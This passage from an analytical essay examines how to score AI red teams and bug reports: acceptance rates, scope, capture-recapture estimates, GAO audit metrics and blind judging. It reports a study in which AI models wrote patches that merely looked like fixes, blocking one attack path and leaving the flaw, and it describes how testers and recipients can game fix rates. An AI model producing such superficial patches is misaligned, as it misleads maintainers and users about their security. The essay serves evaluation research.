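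A developer that decides which flaws are in scope also sets the acceptance rate. Google rejects jailbreak reports, while Anthropic expanded its bug bounty to cover jailbreaks, so a tester's record can depend on which company she tests. Suppose a developer receives 100 accurate reports, of which 70 describe jailbreaks or hallucinations and 30 describe data leaks. If it accepts 24 of the leak reports and rejects the 70 others as out of scope, its acceptance rate is 24%. If it instead sends the 70 to a separate form and doesn't count them, the rate is 80%. The rate will also be 80% once testers learn the rule and stop sending such reports.

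Separate channels of this kind exist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their scope was often unclear even to careful readers of the documentation. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and directs reports of content violations elsewhere.

Scope can also reflect the developer's own interests. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies readily accept reports of model extraction because it threatens their intellectual property, whereas the harm from a hallucination often falls on the user. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents they examined, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incidents come largely from news coverage, which probably favours these subjects over less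 visible security breaches, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks. Even so, a company could fix every flaw within its scope and leave many of the public's complaints unaddressed.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, as anything that allows a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy". A tester could then report the bank's chatbot for giving reckless investment advice even if the card didn't mention such advice, although someone would still have to decide which policies are implicit. They also built a reporting tool that accepts every kind of flaw and can send one report to several developers and public databases. If the recipients published their verdicts, readers could see when one developer accepted a finding that another had ruled out of scope.

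## What the six cases show about scoring a red team

In the six cases, a "fix" ranged from a crash that stopped recurring to a new sentence in a model card. The cases also differed in who decided whether a finding was good.

| Case | Who judges | What counts as accepted | What counts as fixed | Denominator | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code checkers at Facebook and Google | The programmers who own the code | A programmer acts on the report | The warning or crash goes away | Reports shown to programmers | When and how the report arrives |
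| curl | The project's security team | The team confirms a vulnerability | The team changes the code, even for a rejected report | Reports received | A rising standard for "vulnerability" |
| Project Glasswing | Outside firms, for some findings | No count, since "acknowledged" means only a reply | A patch appears after the report | Reports sent, or all candidates | Recent and unreviewed reports |
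| Cobalt's tests of AI applications | Cobalt's own testers | No separate count | The tester can no longer reproduce the flaw | Findings the testers confirmed | Repairs that depend on a model's supplier |
| Outside testing of frontier models | The developer | The answer exceeds the developer's threshold for harm | Retraining, a filter, a ban or a restricted feature | Submissions | A private definition of harm |
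| DEF CON 2024 | Staff acting as the vendor | The judges pay a bounty | The model card changes | Reports submitted | Rules that changed overnight |

In four of the six cases, the recipient or its stand-in judged the findings, so a strict recipient made the testers look worse. Only the published fix rates for Cobalt and Facebook's Sapienz depend on testing the repair. Infer's 70%, Cobalt's 38% and Glasswing's 12% therefore shouldn't be ranked against each other.

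### Equal testers, unequal scores

A ranking can mislead even when everyone uses the same definitions. Suppose two red teams each send 100 reports, of which 90 are valid. The first team's recipient accepts 80% of the valid reports and fixes 75% of those. The second team's recipient accepts 50% and fixes 40% of those.

- **First team:** 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 54%
- **Second team:** 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 18%

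The first team's score is three times as high, although the testers are equally precise. The second team can't close the gap by improving, because its fix rate would rise only to 20% even if all its reports were valid.

Dividing each team's score by the share of valid findings that its recipient normally fixes would correct for the difference between recipients. The first recipient fixes 60% of valid findings and the second fixes 20%, so both teams would score 90%. But this only works if the two teams find flaws that are equally hard to fix and someone other than the recipient decides which findings are valid.

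### How each side can raise the score

A red team can raise its fix rate by not reporting findings that are hard to fix. Suppose a team has 40 valid findings about a chatbot. Half are missing input checks, which the engineers will fix 90% of the time, and half require a redesign, which they will do 30% of the time. If the team reports everything, the engineers fix 24 of 40, or 60%. If it reports only the missing checks, they fix 18 of 20, or 90%. The customer unknowingly loses six repairs, which are probably the most valuable ones, and has no way to find out.

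A red team can raise its fix rate without hiding anything. If its manager rewards a high fix rate, its testers may stop looking for flaws that are hard to repair.

Software engineers ran into a similar problem with code inspections, in which colleagues read a document or program to find its defects. Some organisations set a minimum number of defects per page to catch lazy inspectors. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) warn that such a minimum may tempt inspectors to find just enough defects to pass, whatever the quality of the document.

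Recipients can raise the fix rate by counting fewer findings. A company that has fixed 24 of 60 findings has a fix rate of 40%. If it closes 20 of the unfixed findings as "no longer relevant" and stops counting them, the rate rises to 60% without another repair. Declaring a type of flaw out of scope before the test has the same effect and leaves no closed tickets to question.

A recipient can also make changes mainly to stop the reports. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes a proposal to replace a standard text-copying function in OpenSC, a widely used smart-card library, with a safer one. The proposer noted that the old function attracted attention from code checkers. Eli Schwartz, commenting on a security mailing list, thought the purpose was to reduce automated reports, and that the maintainers didn't necessarily think the code had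 become safer. He may be wrong, and the safer function may have been worth having anyway, but a fix rate would count the change in full either way.

When a company pays for a test, a report full of minor flaws that it quickly fixes makes both the company and its testers look good, so neither has much reason to complain about the score.

### What the host owes the testers

One defence is to settle the terms before the test begins. Cybersecurity teams do this in a document called the rules of engagement, and Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to adopt it. In their list of duties, the host organisation has to:

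- define the scope, the outcomes it wants, the attackers the team should imitate and the evidence its engineers will need for repairs
- give reasonable legal protection to people who test in good faith
- have a disclosure policy that lets the team publish its findings after a grace period
- settle who will coordinate disclosure with other affected parties, and keep the team informed about its progress

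The red team's duties include staying within the agreed bounds and putting the host's goals first.

A host that neglects these duties can cause a low acceptance rate by itself. If a bank never tells the team which attackers it worries about, the team may spend a week on an attack that the bank then dismisses as unrealistic. The team's right to publish also gives the host less reason to close a ticket without fixing the flaw, since readers may learn about it anyway. OpenAI changed ChatGPT to resist the training-data attack only after the researchers had published it.

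The rules can also specify how to count flaws that have no known repair. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific attack that uses it as a separate vulnerability. Security engineers already have some experience of this with Spectre, a weakness in modern processors that is unpatchable in general. The industry blocks particular Spectre attacks where it can and adds safeguards that make the rest harder. A bank that has blocked nine of 12 reported prompt injections could then record a 75% fix rate and still list prompt injection itself as open. The red team would get credit for nine useful reports, and the open listing would make clear that the bank had not solved 75% of the underlying problem.

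### Flaws that would have come to light anyway

Besides leaving out everything the team missed, even an honest fix rate gives full credit for flaws that somebody else was about to find.

Suppose one team's reports lead to 40 fixes, but the owner's next routine scan would have caught 36 of those flaws. Another team's reports lead to ten fixes, and the scan would have caught one of those flaws. The first team has more fixes, but the second found nine flaws the scan would have missed, compared with the first team's four. Speed complicates this comparison, because finding a flaw a year before anyone else is worth much more than finding it a day before.

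Maintainers had already patched 18 of the Glasswing findings before Anthropic reported them, which is a visible part of this problem. In most cases, though, once a maintainer has fixed a flaw, nobody can find out when another tester would have discovered it.

A second team can provide that evidence if the owner delays the repairs. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a method in which one team reviews the code for vulnerabilities, the developers leave them in place, and the quality-assurance team then tests the same code. If the second team finds ten of the first team's 30 flaws, and its testing is typical of what the code would otherwise get, then about a third of the first team's findings would have come to light anyway. The owner knowingly leaves flaws unfixed in the meantime, which is tolerable for an unreleased product but hard to justify for one that people are using.

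### Planting flaws to measure coverage

Coverage is hard to measure without a complete list of flaws, but the owner can estimate it by planting some, a method that *Vulnerability Forecasting* also mentions. If the owner plants 20 flaws and the team finds 12, its coverage of them is 60%. If the team also finds 30 genuine flaws, and genuine flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones, then roughly 30 / 0.6 = 50 genuine flaws exist and 20 are still hidden.

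The estimate depends on the assumption that testers catch planted and genuine flaws at the same rate. An engineer who plants flaws will probably choose familiar mistakes in places that are easy to edit. If testers catch 60% of those but only 20% of the genuine ones, 30 genuine findings mean that 150 genuine flaws exist, but the estimate would be 50. Making realistic flaws takes skilled work, and the owner must remove every planted flaw before release.

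Known flaws in an old version of the product are a cheaper substitute. Facebook did something like this when it checked how many known severe security bugs Zoncolan had detected. The substitute works less well when the tester is an AI model, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of the flaws. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), the host recalls asking a small model to explain a deliberately confusing program, which the model recognised as an entry from a programming contest. Hoodlet, a security researcher at 1Password, says that he and his colleagues avoided this problem in their study by choosing vulnerabilities less than two months old. Such a test quickly becomes outdated, so somebody has to keep finding new flaws for it.

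### Estimating the total from two teams

The owner can also estimate coverage without planting anything, by having two teams search the same system independently and comparing their findings. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks. According to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied it to software inspections in 1992.

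If the first team finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first team finds 30 flaws and the second finds 20, with ten in common. The second team found ten of the first team's 30, which suggests that it finds about a third of all flaws. If so, its 20 findings are about a third of the total, and about 60 flaws exist. Together the teams have found 40 different flaws (30 + 20 − 10), which leaves about 20 that neither has found.

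With small numbers, a slightly different formula works better. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend one devised by the statistician Chapman:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 58 for the same two teams. It also works when the lists have nothing in common, a case where the simpler formula divides by zero.

Both formulas assume that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some flaws are obvious and others are nearly invisible. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws that every team finds and 100 hard ones that each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team will find all 20 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and two teams will have about 21 flaws in common. The simple formula gives 30 × 30 / 21, or about 43 flaws, when there are 120. The teams have found 39 between them, so the owner would expect only four more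 when 81 remain.

The error arises because the overlap consists almost entirely of easy flaws, which makes both teams look thorough even though they have found few of the hard ones. Two teams that use the same AI model are likely to make this worse, since they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. If the teams instead divide the work, with one attacking the chatbot and the other its database, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

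Briand and colleagues found the same tendency to underestimate when they compared several versions of the method using inspections of requirements documents. The estimates were also rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and they improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience.

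El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about two inspectors, but they tested whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again, which is easier than estimating the number of flaws accurately. An estimate can be off by 20 flaws and still lead to the right decision if the owner would want another search at both the estimated and the true number. Across 48 simulated combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

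A red team's customer could also ask the testers how much they think they missed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' own estimates of their effectiveness had a median error of zero. They add, however, that relying on such estimates alone would make the decision less transparent. Testers whose fee or reputation depends on the answer may also be less candid than those inspectors.

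### When is it the same flaw?

The two-team method also requires somebody to decide which findings match. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether two jailbreaks match if they use the same trick but different wording. If a strict reviewer finds only five matches between one team's 30 findings and the other's 20, the estimate doubles to 120, while a lenient reviewer who finds 15 brings it down to 40.

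*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects using the method with fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many unusual inputs until it crashes. It is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and a fuzzer's results aren't statistically independent in the way the formula requires. The paper concludes that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities that remain.

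*STADS* (2018) takes a more hopeful view and needs only one tester. It treats each new kind of program behaviour as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal another:

chance of something new = kinds seen exactly once / inputs tried

A tester who keeps finding new kinds of failure probably has more to discover. Suppose an automated attacker sends a chatbot 10,000 messages and finds five kinds of failure exactly once each. The chance that the next message reveals a new kind is about 5 in 10,000, so finding one should take about 2,000 more messages on average.

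This is useful for deciding when to stop running an attacker, because it shows when more of the same testing will find little. It doesn't measure how much a different attacker would find. A program that writes only in English could stop finding new failures while the chatbot remained highly vulnerable to attacks in Japanese.

### Counting by reporting date

The usual correction for censoring is to group reports by date and give recipients the same time to act on each group. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has judged itself this way for years. Like a red team, it finds faults that only other people can fix.

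GAO long measured the share of its recommendations that agencies had implemented after four years, but switched to five years in fiscal year 2025. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations in its 2020 reports by the end of September 2025, short of the 80% target.

The previous year's rate was 70%, seven percentage points lower, but the longer window probably accounts for about four of those points. In GAO's historical data, the rate typically rises from 70% after four years to 74% after five. This calculation is possible because GAO discloses and explains the change in window.

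More recently, GAO said that agencies have implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations it has made since 2010. Agencies have had 15 years to act on some of these recommendations and only months to act on others, so this rate doesn't show that they respond better to cybersecurity advice.

GAO is fairly strict about what it counts. Its staff must verify that an agency has fully carried out the recommendation, and a senior executive and GAO's quality-assurance office review the result. Still, GAO is judging its own success, as Cobalt's testers are when they retest a flaw they reported.

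GAO uses an uptake rate as a performance measure, but it also acknowledges that the rate depends partly on how quickly agencies act, which it lists among the factors beyond its control. Rates differ between agencies even though GAO evaluates them all. According to the website Legis1, the Department of Energy's five-year rate is 73%, four points below the government-wide figure. That gap is small, and some of it may come from the recommendations rather than the department.

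GAO tries to increase uptake of its recommendations in ways that a red team could copy. It follows up at least once a year and meets officials to find out what is causing delays. In 2025 it also wrote to the heads of 31 departments and agencies about its most important open recommendations. It tries to make recommendations specific, feasible and cost-effective, and to address them to people with the authority to act. This is good practice, though an auditor who cared only about the score might treat feasibility as a reason to recommend only easy changes.

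GAO also aims for only 60% of its new reports to contain recommendations, because Congress sometimes just needs information. This target reduces the pressure to produce recommendations for their own sake. Similarly, a red team that reports "we attacked this for three weeks and it held" has done something useful, and that could be written into its contract.

The main drawback of a fixed window is delay. GAO's 2025 rate covers work from 2020, and a chatbot's owner may replace the model several times in five years. Windows of 30 and 90 days would suit AI products better, but even these exclude a lot of recent work. At Glasswing's average of about 21 reports a day, a 90-day rule would leave out roughly 1,900 of the 5,087 reports in November's count.

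### Weighting by severity

Besides counting recommendations, GAO adds up the money its work saves, which came to $62.7 billion in fiscal year 2025. One item, better controls against fraud in pandemic loans, accounted for $16.6 billion, more than a quarter of the total, but it would have barely changed a count of implemented recommendations.

GAO's dollar figures have safeguards. GAO takes most of its estimates from outside sources, such as the agency concerned or the Congressional Budget Office. Its staff must also document a causal link between GAO's work and a benefit before claiming it, which helps exclude savings that would have happened anyway.

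Security flaws rarely have a price, so a red team would have to use points. Suppose a customer fixes all ten of a team's low-severity findings and neither of its two high-severity ones. The ordinary fix rate is 83%. If a high-severity finding counts as much as ten low ones, the weighted rate is 33%. If it counts as much as three, the rate is 63%. The score depends largely on whoever chooses the weight, and nobody can say which weight is right.

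Weights also give testers a reason to exaggerate severity and recipients a reason to play it down. Even without that incentive, Claude rated findings as serious far more often than the maintainers did in Glasswing. Publishing a separate rate for each level of severity is simpler and lets readers apply their own weights. Cobalt does a version of this with its figures for serious findings.

### Judges who don't know the source

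A maintainer who has read 50 bad AI-written reports may give the next one less attention than it deserves, and may give a famous researcher's report more. To remove this bias, an organiser can strip the names from reports from several sources, put the reports into a common format, mix them and give them to independent judges.

Some of the cases partly separated the judge from the people with a stake in the verdict. Outside firms review many of Glasswing's findings, and DEF CON participants could appeal to independent experts. But even an independent judge may know who submitted the report.

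The most useful result would be separate estimates for the tester and the recipient. Suppose judges find 40 of 50 reports valid, and the recipient had accepted 24 of the valid reports and one of the ten false ones. The tester's precision is then 80%, and the recipient accepts 60% of valid reports and 10% of false ones. The overall acceptance rate of 50% combines the tester's precision with the recipient's judgment.

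The curl team found that judging reports takes time. Judging a random sample takes less, but with 50 reports, the 80% figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Hiding each report's source may not fully work, because judges can often recognise an AI-written report by its length and style. Rewriting every report would solve that but also erase differences in clarity, which are part of what a good tester provides.

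### Patches that only look like fixes

All of these corrections assume that a recorded fix is really a fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this when AI models write the patches. 1Password calls the patches FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

The researchers chose six recent vulnerabilities that took changes in several places to repair, all in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome. ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked up the official patch, which left 6,080.

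| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The headline that half of AI patches don't work refers to the last row. An equally fair headline would be that three-quarters of them weren't clean repairs.

Some of the successes were also fragile. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows blocked the route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. In one case, the program Spring AI passed users' text to a component that could run it as commands. The proper repair was to replace that component with a restricted one, but the models often disabled certain characters in the text instead. This may stop the known attack, but another attacker might do the same damage with different characters.

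If a maintainer had merged all 6,080 patches and closed the tickets, the fix rate would have been 100%. Only 46% of the patches removed the flaw without adding another, and at most about 31% did so without this kind of fragility. A tester who reran only the original attack would have caught many of the failures but probably missed most of the fragile patches.

The figure of one half doesn't apply to AI patches in general, because 1Password deliberately chose difficult vulnerabilities. Success also varied widely between them. 1Password limited cost and tools too, and says critics have suggested that these limits may have held the models back. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports much better results on small pieces of code, with three models repairing 42 of 46, 44 of 44 and 43 of 45 of the flaws they detected. A programmer's first attempt at 1Password's six vulnerabilities might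 also have failed quite often. But a red team's most valuable findings tend to resemble the difficult cases more than the small ones, so fixes for those findings most need checking.

1Password spent between two and three dollars to generate a patch and run the automated checks. At a success rate of 26%, a clean patch would take about four attempts and cost around $10. Someone would still have to identify the clean patch among the four, and 1Password's figure excludes that work. Anthropic, whose model was in the study, told the company that verification should involve running the software instead of only inspecting the patch, and that human experts should make the final decision.

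Retests need test programs, which often don't exist. *cve bench*, a benchmark of 20 known vulnerabilities, was going to use the maintainers' own tests, but many fixes had none. Writing the tests by hand was slow, so the developer had Claude write them and checked that each one failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the repaired code. This makes the basic retest much less work. Testing variants is harder, because somebody has to imagine what an attacker would try next.

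Even a patch that passes every test protects users only after they install it. SRLabs lists four steps for an open-source finding: maintainers accept the report, merge a fix and release it, and then downstream users adopt it. In February 2026, Joe Malcolm pointed out on a security mailing list that two of three example flaws Anthropic had publicised didn't appear to have a fix in any release. A count of merged fixes would have included flaws that every user still had.

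### Testing the report itself

Infer's move to code review and Google's rewritten warning suggest that presentation affects what recipients do, but both were only before-and-after comparisons.

A programme could settle whether the format affects acceptance by randomly assigning each new finding to one of two formats and comparing the acceptance rates. With enough findings, the two groups would be about equally serious and valid, and the recipients would be the same, so any sizeable difference would come from the format.

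The programme would need about 350 reports in each format to reliably detect a rise in acceptance from 60% to 70%. Glasswing sends that many in about five weeks, while curl would need most of two years to receive them. The true requirement is higher, because many reports go to the same few maintainers and their verdicts aren't independent. It would also be unethical to waste maintainers' time by giving half of them a report without a way to reproduce the flaw, so both formats should be ones that a reasonable tester might use.

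1Password ran a similar comparison with AI models as the recipients. It gave the models each vulnerability along with guidance, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, about its cause and repair. The models produced clean patches 31% of the time with carefully checked guidance and 15% of the time with incorrect guidance. A tester who finds a real flaw but misdiagnoses it could therefore halve the chance of a clean repair. Experiments like this are much easier with a model than with a maintainer, because researchers can give the model the same flaw hundreds of times and it won't remember the previous report.
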